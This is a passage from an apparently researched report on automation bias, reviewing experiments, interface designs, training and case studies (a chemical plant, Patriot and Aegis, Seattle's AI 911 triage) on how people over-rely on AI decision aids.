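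Other results from the study show that such signals are hard to interpret. Participants who said that the AI added to their workload also had faster reactions and lower skin conductance, which Abbas and colleagues call contradictory. Those who thought it important to check the AI's suggestions opened more plant screens and had longer fixations, which a system might classify as confusion.

Abbas and colleagues also compared a participant who used both the suggestions and the written procedures with one who used only the suggestions and their exact settings. The participant who used both recovered more slowly, faced more alarms and had higher skin conductance. The advice in this experiment was designed to be right, so checking it took time and brought little visible benefit. Two participants are too few to generalize from, but an automatic assessment would probably have rated the one who cross-checked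 as the weaker operator.

The following feedback loop is an inference from these results. The plant study could not have shown it, because its advice did not adapt to the participants.

1. The aid is right about a series of routine faults, and the operator begins to accept its advice without looking at the gauges.
2. The operator reacts faster, opens fewer screens and shows fewer signs of stress.
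3. The system classifies the operator as competent and calm.
4. It removes reminders to check, shortens its explanations or lets the operator approve several steps at once.
5. The operator checks even less, and the signals look even better.
6. The aid misdiagnoses an unfamiliar fault. The operator calmly accepts the diagnosis, and nothing in the signals indicates a problem.

The correlations give some support to the first two steps, while the next two depend on the design. If the system gave a calm operator more work, as the flight experiments did in quiet periods, it would break the loop at the fourth step. The same estimate of the operator's state could therefore increase or reduce over-reliance, depending on how the designer uses it.

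The system might misclassify a careful operator's slow reactions and frequent checks as signs of overload. It might then hide readings and give firmer recommendations, which would leave the operator with less evidence for catching a mistake.

The problem would remain even without the body sensors. One input to the operator-failure model of Abbas and colleagues is the difference between the setting the AI suggests and the one the operator chooses. In the plant study, they treated the AI's suggestion as the best setting and used this difference to judge participants' performance. A model trained on such data could learn to treat agreement with the AI as a sign of success.

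Suppose the AI suggests a nitrogen flow of 4.1 when the tank needs 6.5. An operator who copies the suggestion differs from it by zero, while one who finds the right value differs from it by 2.4, so the model might warn the operator who was right. The checks on operators' actions that Abbas and colleagues propose could also discourage operators from correcting the advice if the checks and the advice came from the same source.

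Gaze on the raw data could help to separate mastery from over-reliance. Suppose that 60% of calm, fast operators understand the fault and 40% are over-relying on the aid. Those who understand it look at the decisive gauge before accepting advice in 85% of cases, and the others in 20%. If an operator accepts without looking, the probability of over-reliance rises from 40% to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.15) ≈ 78%.

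If the operator does look, it falls to about 14%. Pulse would add nothing in this example because everyone is equally calm.

Gaze data does not conclusively show whether an operator is over-relying on the aid either. An expert may have read the gauge a minute earlier, and an operator may look at a reading without taking it in, or see that it contradicts the aid and still believe the aid. A log of which screens the operator opens could be a cheaper substitute for eye tracking if the decisive reading is on a separate screen.

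Researchers could begin with the plant study's existing recordings, which are public (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas, 2024). A new analysis could check whether the correlations between trust and calm hold after adjusting for each person's normal pulse, and whether the calmest participants also looked at fewer readings. It could not show which participants would have accepted bad advice, because that requires an experiment in which the advice is sometimes wrong.

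### An experiment that could settle the question

Such an experiment would randomly assign operators to adaptive support, fixed support or no support, and give all three groups the same faults. The aid would give correct advice on some faults and, on others, wrong advice that operators could detect by checking an available reading. The group without support would show how hard each fault was. The table shows invented results for the share of faults that operators handle correctly.

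| Support | Faults with right advice | Faults with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Fixed | 85% | 35% |
| Adaptive, if it reduces over-reliance | 85% | 50% |
| Adaptive, if it adds to over-reliance | 85% | 20% |

In this example, wrong advice lowers performance by 25 percentage points with fixed support and by either 10 or 40 with adaptive support. It is equally necessary to measure the effect of right advice, because wrong advice would also do little harm if operators ignored the aid.

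The wrong advice should be rare, as it would be in practice, and some of it should come when operators are busiest. A fourth group could receive the same changes in help as the adaptive group, but with the timing copied from another operator. This would show whether adapting to the individual matters or whether any variation is enough. Some runs could record pulse and gaze without using them to adjust the help, to show which signal better predicts who will accept wrong advice.

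The main obstacle is the number of operators needed. If each operator met just one wrong recommendation, a study would need about 170 operators per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 35%. The follow-up flight experiment had eight pilots per group. Giving each operator several wrong recommendations would reduce the number needed, but operators might become more careful after the first one they caught. Spreading the sessions over weeks or months, with many correct recommendations in between, would reduce this problem and also give over-reliance time to develop.

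## Interface designs meant to keep operators checking

An operator can catch wrong advice from any aid, adaptive or not, only by comparing it with something else, such as a gauge or their own diagnosis. Designers encourage this either by adding information to the display, such as the system's confidence or its reasons, or by making advice slower to accept. Extra information takes up little time but often fails to reduce over-reliance. Slowing operators down has worked better, but they may not have time for the delay.

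### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence label such as "highly confident" or "80%" should let operators focus their checking on the advice most likely to be wrong. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft showed less automation bias when the aid displayed its confidence in each case than when they knew only its overall reliability. But according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

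Tatasciore and colleagues saw a similar pattern among 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions with advice from an aid that was 75% reliable. About half the students also saw labels showing whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed or workload. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and took longer to decide.

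An invented example shows why the gains and losses can cancel out. An aid chooses between two options 100 times and is right in 45 of 50 high-confidence cases and 30 of 50 low-confidence cases. An operator who always accepts its advice is right 75 times. One who rejects all the low-confidence advice does worse, with 45 + 20 = 65 correct. An operator who instead checks the low-confidence cases and gets 80% of them right has 45 + 40 = 85 correct. In this example, the low-confidence label improves results only if the operator responds by checking the advice rather than rejecting it.

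The form of the label may matter too. Some studies found that alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms with only two levels. But Bartlett and McCarley found that people judging coloured dots made no better use of an aid when shown a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1. The interval check in the formaldehyde plant also conveys uncertainty by showing the operator a range when the two models disagree.

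All these displays depend on the system's own confidence estimate, which can be high even when the diagnosis is wrong, as in the earlier example of the broken flow gauge.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation should help an operator spot mistakes in the system's reasoning, but it can also make the advice more convincing even when it is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often do not make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias.

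In one of these studies, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps that highlighted the areas on which the AI based its suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the heatmaps tended to lead to over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. The overall differences between the groups were not significant. In another study, explanations made users more confident in themselves but did not correct the over-reliance of people who had first seen the system perform well.

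Changing the length or format of an explanation doesn't reliably help. Romeo and Conti describe research in which complex explanations overloaded people and very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, none of several kinds of explanation made them significantly better at detecting wrong recommendations.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with 23 professionals caring for cancer patients with COVID-19. The participants decided whether to admit each of ten fictional patients to hospital. For the first five they saw only a risk score and a recommendation. For the other five they also saw which features had contributed to the score and how earlier patients had fared. The explanations did not significantly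 change trust, satisfaction or understanding of the model.

Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias in some respects but increased over-reliance for a significant set of participants. The evidence on wrong advice is limited because each half of the test included only one patient whom the model wrongly recommended sending home. These two patients had different conditions, so a difference between the halves could come from the cases instead of the explanations. Both had dangerous complications of cancer treatment, which the model was not built to assess. Its explanation could list the factors it had used, but a clinician had to notice that these complications were missing.

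*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefits, so they should check when it takes little effort compared with the alternatives. In five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze.

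A plant operator is likely to find the explanation "nitrogen flow 1.2, should be 4.0" more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, because they can check it with one glance at the flow gauge. But if the gauge is broken, that check will confirm a false diagnosis, so the explanation should point to a reading that the aid has not already used.

### Showing the data and the likely consequences

A display can also show the raw data beside the advice and explain how the system used the data to reach it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) with 193 people, mostly students, who did a similar vehicle task. For each of 120 missions, participants had 60 seconds to accept the aid's choice of vehicle or take the alternative. They also had to say whether the aid's information was accurate.

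All participants saw the aid's final scores and a map showing hazards, such as thunderstorms, and the vehicles' travel times, fuel use and visibility to others. Half had a more detailed score chart, which also showed the hazards the aid had counted and how much each had changed a score. If the aid had overlooked a storm, the storm appeared on the map but not on this chart. The aid was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others.

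| | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, with its accuracy judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time per correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrong advice rejected, with the 90% reliable aid | 67% | 65% |

The extra detail saved 4.5 seconds per correct decision, perhaps because participants could read it as symbols and bars instead of text. It also prevented under-reliance on the 65% reliable aid. But it did not help participants catch the rare errors of the 90% reliable aid, and they still accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations.

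Participants using the detailed display rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one (p = 0.02). Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the details less when the aid was usually right. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the broader test of whether detail and reliability interacted was not significant (p = 0.12). The 90% reliable aid also gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, and its advice was still right on some of those. The researchers did not track participants' eye movements, so they cannot say whether people ignored the details or misunderstood them.

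Getting operators to check more, for example by showing them data without a recommendation, does not always improve their decisions. A later experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues), tested extra information with and without a recommendation. Participants seemed to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Romeo and Conti also describe a study in which 93 people chose job candidates. Those who saw a single overall score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were no worse.

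"What if" displays extend this idea by showing what would happen after each possible action. In the nitrogen failure, an aid could plot the expected tank pressure for the next ten minutes with and without the backup supply. The detailed display in the vehicle experiment was a limited version of this, showing the projected effect of each hazard. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes similar displays that led to faster responses to minor and major system upsets.

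Operators can also soon check a projected curve against the plant's actual readings. If the real pressure departs from the curve, the diagnosis is probably wrong, and the operator can see this without understanding the model. However, the operator may already have acted by the time the two lines separate.

### Asking for the operator's answer first

Other designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, deliberately slow people down. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

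*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test of such designs with AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence rating. Others had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

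When the AI was wrong, participants in the three slower designs chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8%. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so the slower designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Across all questions, however, the slower designs did no better than immediate advice, which suggests that people also used correct advice less.

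The three slower designs did not differ significantly from each other, so a designer has little reason to choose the 30-second wait over a button that takes a second to press. However, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) examines how answering before seeing the AI's recommendation affects speed and accuracy when people are in a hurry. In the second experiment, 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants worked with countdown timers on the screen. The last column shows how often participants gave the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong.

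| Timers | When the advice appeared | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Immediately | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| No | After the person's own answer | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Yes | Immediately | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Yes | After the person's own answer | 55 | 76% | 44% |

Without timers, it made no significant difference whether people answered before seeing the advice or got it immediately. With timers, answering first reduced over-reliance by 15 percentage points but added 14 seconds per puzzle, about a third of the time people took with immediate advice. Since about 40 in 100 recommendations were poor, people would follow roughly six fewer poor recommendations per 100 puzzles and spend 1,400 more seconds, or nearly four minutes for each poor recommendation avoided. Overall accuracy scores did not differ significantly.

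The puzzles stayed the same while people thought, and all the necessary information was on the screen. In an emergency, a tank can keep losing pressure while the operator thinks, and an operator who does not recognise the fault may need much longer than 14 seconds to form a first opinion.

Having operators answer before seeing the AI's answer can also create new errors. Romeo and Conti describe a study of radiologists and cardiologists in which those who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and sometimes became too trusting of the AI in later cases when it agreed.

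More recent tests have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several designs on decisions about managing diabetes. Questions from the AI and requests for the user's feedback encouraged reflection but may have lowered performance, probably because they caused extra effort and suspicion. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

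Time pressure may reverse the benefit of delaying a recommendation. *Who Thinks First* (2026) cites an experiment in which early access to a language model helped people think critically when time was short, but could harm their thinking when they had enough time. The paper itself studies a delay that ends when the user has engaged with the problem, rather than after a fixed period. In a control room, the recommendation could appear as soon as the operator opened the screen with the relevant readings, so an operator who had already looked at them would not have to wait.

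### Cues that appear when trust seems too high

Permanent reliability indicators are easy to ignore, and monitoring them adds to workload. An interface can instead show a cue only when the operator seems to trust the system too much. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this online with 116 participants, who used a simulated drone to look for potholes at up to 30 places. At each place, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves.

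The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. Okamura and Yamada designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75% of the time. Participants who chose automatic inspection in bad weather were therefore relying on the less accurate option. If they did this at least twice in three successive places, the software gave a cue. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the words "This choice might not be a good idea".

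Although a reliability indicator was on the screen throughout, only participants with cues changed their behaviour when the weather worsened. One of the cue groups also distinguished potholes from intact road significantly better than the group without cues. The visual cues lasted only two seconds, so most of the extra time came from the manual inspections they prompted.

This method works only if the software can detect that its own performance has fallen below the person's. Okamura and Yamada set both performance levels in advance. In a plant, the software might detect a failed sensor or conditions outside its tested range, but it won't detect that it has misdiagnosed a fault its model does not include. An operator who accepts that diagnosis will therefore appear to trust the software appropriately.

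Later systems are designed to time their cues better. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which predicts how a cue would affect the user's reliance before deciding whether to show it. However, Romeo and Conti cite a 2025 study of 160 students in which feedback about trust did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

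Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two designs for operators who see contrary evidence but follow the advice anyway, the strong form of automation bias. A reflection machine displays questions about the advice before the operator acts on it, such as "What else could explain the low flow?" A defeater presents evidence against the advice. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt the data behind the advice, for example by showing that the flow gauge has given erratic readings all morning. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, for example by showing that the supply line still has normal pressure.

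Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters to counter automation bias because they give the operator a specific reason to doubt the advice. A question leaves the operator to find the reason, which is harder during an alarm flood. But a defeater needs evidence that the diagnosis has not taken into account. If the software can read the supply line pressure, it should first use that reading to improve its diagnosis. Defeaters are therefore most useful when they come from a separate system, or when the best diagnosis is only slightly more probable than the next one.

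Both designs can become a formality. An operator who sees the same question repeatedly may learn to click through it, and too many defeaters would leave the operator to make the whole diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest varied, unpredictable follow-up questions, but these take longer to read and answer than familiar ones.

Their paper is conceptual and reports no trial of either design. They recommend the designs for tasks "without stringent time pressures" and accept that people who must decide within seconds may have no time for structured reflection. In such settings, they suggest reflecting earlier, such as when a team plans an operation.

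### One emergency with two interfaces

In an illustration with assumed times, an aid detects a low nitrogen flow and reports that the main supply has failed. The tank will reach its pressure limit 240 seconds after the message appears, and the backup takes 120 seconds to start.

The first interface shows "Main nitrogen supply has failed. Switch to backup." The second shows "Main nitrogen supply may have failed. Enter the pressure on the supply line gauge." This gauge is on the control room panel and is not connected to the software, so it provides independent evidence. Asking for a number also makes it harder for operators to confirm the check without looking at the gauge.

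| Step | Bare instruction | One check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message | 10 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Find and read the gauge | – | 10 seconds |
| Enter the number | – | 3 seconds |
| Switch to the backup | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Wait for the backup to start | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Total | 135 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Time left before the limit | 105 seconds | 90 seconds |

If the supply has failed, both operators save the tank, though the check delays the second by 15 seconds. If the flow gauge is broken and the supply is fine, the first operator disconnects a working supply and leaves the tank short of nitrogen for two minutes. The second operator sees that the pressure is normal, leaves the supply connected and sends a field operator to inspect the gauge.

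These totals apply when the operator reads the message immediately. With the bare instruction, the operator can start reading up to 105 seconds after the message appears and still save the tank, but the check reduces that limit to 90 seconds. The check therefore causes a failure only when the operator starts reading between 90 and 105 seconds after the message appears.

### When a check is worth the time

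The main objection to all these delays is that they take time when operators have the least of it. Swaroop's results partly support this, because answering first added far more time, relative to the total, when people were in a hurry. But over-reliance was also highest then, so dropping every check in an emergency would remove checks when people most need them. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much harm a delay would do.

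In the nitrogen example, suppose that 5% of operators start reading in the critical 15 seconds and that the check prevents 60% of wrong switches. If the advice is wrong with probability q, and a wrong switch does as much harm as a late one, the check is worthwhile when

0.6q > 0.05(1 − q),

or when q is above about 8%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the harm.

| Harm from a wrong action compared with a late one | The check is worthwhile if the advice is wrong more than |
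|---|---|
| One tenth | 45% of the time |
| Equal | 8% of the time |
| Ten times | 0.8% of the time |

The usual advice is that designers should reserve checks for actions that can't be undone or cases where the evidence is weak. Shutting down an aircraft engine deserves a check even if the aid is right 99% of the time, but silencing a minor alarm doesn't, because the operator can easily restore it. When acting late would be catastrophic and acting wrongly only inconvenient, operators should act first and check afterwards.

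Checks could also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from participants' behaviour in the first half of the session who would over-rely in the second. Under time pressure, the half of participants who over-relied more scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered before seeing the advice, compared with 55% when the advice came immediately. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with immediate advice. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers identified over-reliance using recommendations they knew to be poor. Plant staff would rarely know during an emergency which recommendations were poor.

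Occasional checks may also make people less careful when there is no check. In the same experiment, participants without timers over-relied on immediate advice more when it was mixed with other forms of help than when they always received it. Swaroop and colleagues did not find this effect under time pressure, but operators could still come to treat the absence of a check as a sign that the advice is safe.

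Showing a check only when the software rates its evidence as weak could be dangerous, because the software can give a high confidence rating to a misdiagnosis caused by a broken gauge. A check attached to an irreversible action would appear however confident the software was.

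## Training, testing, organisation and law

Operators can make better use of a check if they already know how the aid goes wrong. A simulator can show them these errors safely, whereas they may learn too slowly at work. If an aid makes five recommendations per shift and one in a thousand is wrong, an operator will receive a wrong one about once every 200 shifts, which is more than a year's work for someone on twelve-hour shifts.

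### Training with an aid that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who experienced an aid's failures with people who were only warned about them. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed the repair steps. All the students first practised diagnosing faults by hand, and the experimenters warned them that the aid could fail. In training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and handled all ten correctly for the others.

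In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last. The analysis left out one student who had not followed the instructions.

| | Met missed faults in training | Only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
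| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Training that included faults the system missed greatly reduced omission errors the first time it missed a fault afterwards. Only two of the 11 students trained this way (18%) made the error. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The other group had learned the same lesson by the second miss, but in a real plant the first miss might cause an accident.

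Commission errors did not fall. The comparison in the last row of the table is imperfect because both groups had seen the aid miss two faults by then. But the two groups had also checked the aid's diagnoses equally over the first nine faults, opening about 60% of the relevant readings. The students seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately and lost confidence only in the alarm.

An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had been given wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the plant more closely when the aid was silent.

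*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested the effect of a wrong diagnosis with 88 students and a newer version of the same simulation. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the working session. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Two of the 44 students (4.5%) who had experienced the early error followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%).

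After the early error, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but in the two-hour groups, the students who had met the error kept checking 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others. Whether the difference would last for months is unknown.

Eleven students followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked all the relevant readings. The other five had opened every one, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Teaching operators which readings to open is therefore not enough. Trainers could also ask them to state the expected value before they look, which makes a mismatch harder to miss.

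The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Instructions alone did little in the first experiment, where 80% of the students who had only heard a warning overlooked the first fault that the automation missed. People who had experienced failures made fewer errors, but only of the kind they had already encountered.

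Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function of an aid. Training for an adaptive aid should also include cases where the system hides minor alarms from an operator who is coping, and cases where it fails to detect that an operator is struggling.

### Practice without the aid

Operators also need to be able to work when the aid is off. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people who had used the most automated of the tested aids had trouble returning to manual work. Operators also need manual skill while the aid is running, to recognise a wrong diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of manual diagnosis, and far fewer of them followed wrong advice than in the 2008 experiment. The test may have contributed to this, but the two experiments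 also differed in other ways.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), who works at the Halden project, asks whether people who have only ever monitored and reviewed will still be able to intervene. He also suggests, calling it a "wild idea", that a language model could deliberately mix good and bad advice to keep operators active.

Deliberately giving operators false advice in a simulator would amount to the training described above. In a working plant it would be dangerous unless the software withdrew the advice before anyone could act on it. Airport X-ray machines can already do something similar, inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags and notifying the screener immediately afterwards. A screener can stop the belt for a few seconds, but false advice during an alarm flood would add to the work of an operator who has no time to spare, so it would be sensible only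 in quiet periods.

### Testing people and software together

Training prepares people for an aid's failures, but before buying an aid, a plant also needs to find out how people perform with it. The Ohio State University researchers who ran the nursing study argue that testing the software alone cannot show this. They propose testing people and software together, on cases where the software performs well, moderately and badly. Testing only cases where it performs well would measure the benefit of correct advice but miss the harm from wrong advice.

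They also have a preliminary list of design principles, the first of which is that a machine should show people how it is misaligned with the world, even when it has not detected the misalignment. Asking the operator for an independent reading, such as the supply line pressure in the earlier example, partly achieves this. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, regards such principles as only a first step, to be followed by tests with people.

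Like the experiment outlined earlier, such a test needs separate measures for right and wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also describes agreement with the AI as a measure of reliance, but agreement alone can hide whether operators followed right or wrong advice. In an invented example, two crews each receive 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
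|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Agreement with the aid | 80% | 80% |

Crew A can tell good advice from bad, while crew B accepts four recommendations in five whatever their quality. Their agreement rates are identical.

A plant could apply the proposal to the nitrogen failure by having every crew face each kind of case, in a varied order and mixed with routine work.

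| Condition | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The supply fails and operators have only the gauges | Share of faults handled, time taken |
| Good advice | The aid correctly recommends the backup supply | Share accepted, time saved |
| Mediocre advice | The aid names the right fault but gives a wide range of settings | Settings chosen, readings checked |
| Wrong advice | The aid blames the supply, but the flow gauge is broken | Share rejected, time to find the real fault |
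| Silence | The aid misses the falling pressure | Share who notice, time taken |
| Wrong estimate of the operator | The aid hides minor alarms from an operator who is coping | Hidden alarms missed, whether the operator notices the change |

Before the test, the plant should set a limit on how much worse operators may perform when the aid is wrong than when they have no aid. Otherwise, a large average benefit could make any result look acceptable.

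Even a perfect result would leave considerable uncertainty. If n operators each meet one wrong recommendation and all reject it, the highest error rate p that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

With 20 operators, p is about 14%, and with 30 it is about 10%. Most of the Ohio State laboratory's projects have 20 to 30 participants. A test of that size can expose a bad design but is too small to show that operators will catch nearly every error.

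### What the safety claim rests on

Nuclear safety requires far more certainty than such tests can provide. Bye notes that AI engineers may speak of 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure.

Bye suggests that the safety claim could instead rest on conventional systems rather than the AI. Engineers first limit the AI's inputs and outputs so that they can test it for its intended use. Separate protections, such as an automatic shutdown system, then limit the consequences if it fails. The AI can improve everyday operation, while engineers assume in the formal safety case that it will sometimes be wrong.

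Suppose that wrong advice leads to a dangerous action in one event in 1,000, and that the shutdown system fails one time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both occur in one event in ten million. If instead the broken sensor that caused the wrong advice also disables the shutdown system in one of every 100 dangerous actions, both occur in about one event in 100,000, which is 100 times as often. Bye raises this concern, asking whether AI could introduce hidden links and common causes of failure that nobody has considered.

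The argument is convincing when the shutdown system can stop the adviser's worst mistake, but weaker when operators can override automatic protection. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators who misunderstood the state of the reactor cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically. An aid that reinforced such a misunderstanding could lead an operator to override the protection. The argument is weaker still for emergency dispatch, because no independent system sends an ambulance when a dispatcher wrongly decides against one.

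### Patriot and Aegis

Where people are the last safeguard, their employer's rules strongly affect how they use the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can help identify them, and can fire with or without a human decision. The systems have similar technical modes, but the two services use them differently.

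Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, because a ballistic missile leaves crews very little time to decide. Critics said training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In the third, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, so that incident was not a case of Patriot operators following bad advice.

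According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified target. Human approval was required, but the crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating rules, so automation bias was one cause among several.

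The Navy gives people a larger role. Several sailors work on identifying each radar contact, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one.

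The comparison suggests that doctrine can push people towards over-reliance or under-reliance, but a few accidents cannot show how strong the effect is. The 1991 manual came after the Vincennes incident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

A chemical plant or dispatch centre makes similar choices when it sets an aid's default mode, rewards fast responses or requires a written reason for overriding the advice. If operators have to explain only their overrides, accepting wrong advice becomes easier than rejecting it. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations would remove that imbalance.

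### AI on Seattle's 911 calls

The Seattle Fire Department relies on the same safeguard as the Patriot crews did, a person who makes the final decision. Beekman (2026) reports in the Seattle Times that software from the Danish company Corti listens to the city's 911 medical calls and sometimes shows dispatchers a pop-up alert, prompting them to transfer the caller to nurses at a call centre in Texas instead of sending an ambulance immediately. According to GeekWire (2026), the live prompts began in December 2023.

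The department confirmed in May 2026 that it had not told callers about the system or held a public review. *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the system had also not gone through the review that Seattle's surveillance ordinance provides for. The department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment*, which calls the system a pilot, is dated 31 August 2026, two years and eight months after the live prompts began.

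A city technology officer had already warned in 2019, when the department was experimenting with AI for medical calls, that it could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to inform the public, but these "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a Seattle Times story. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that in November 2026 experts called on the department to suspend the AI until it completes a public evaluation.

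Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council in September that dispatchers make the final decision and that the department needs help with a rapidly rising number of calls, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). He also acknowledged a gap in tracking the calls. He spoke two months before the story about the memo, so his remarks do not answer the memo's warnings.

Leaving the decision to dispatchers helps only if they can recognise a wrong prompt. A wrong prompt is also more harmful in Seattle than in the Copenhagen trial. It encourages dispatchers to withhold an ambulance from someone who may need it, whereas false alerts in Copenhagen encouraged them to send help that nobody needed. GeekWire reports that the department's medical director credited the software with an increase in referrals to the nurse line, which shows that the prompts change decisions but not that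 the new decisions are right.

An evaluation would have to follow diverted callers and count how many turned out to need an ambulance. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that the council is considering one part of this, tracking ambulance waiting times.

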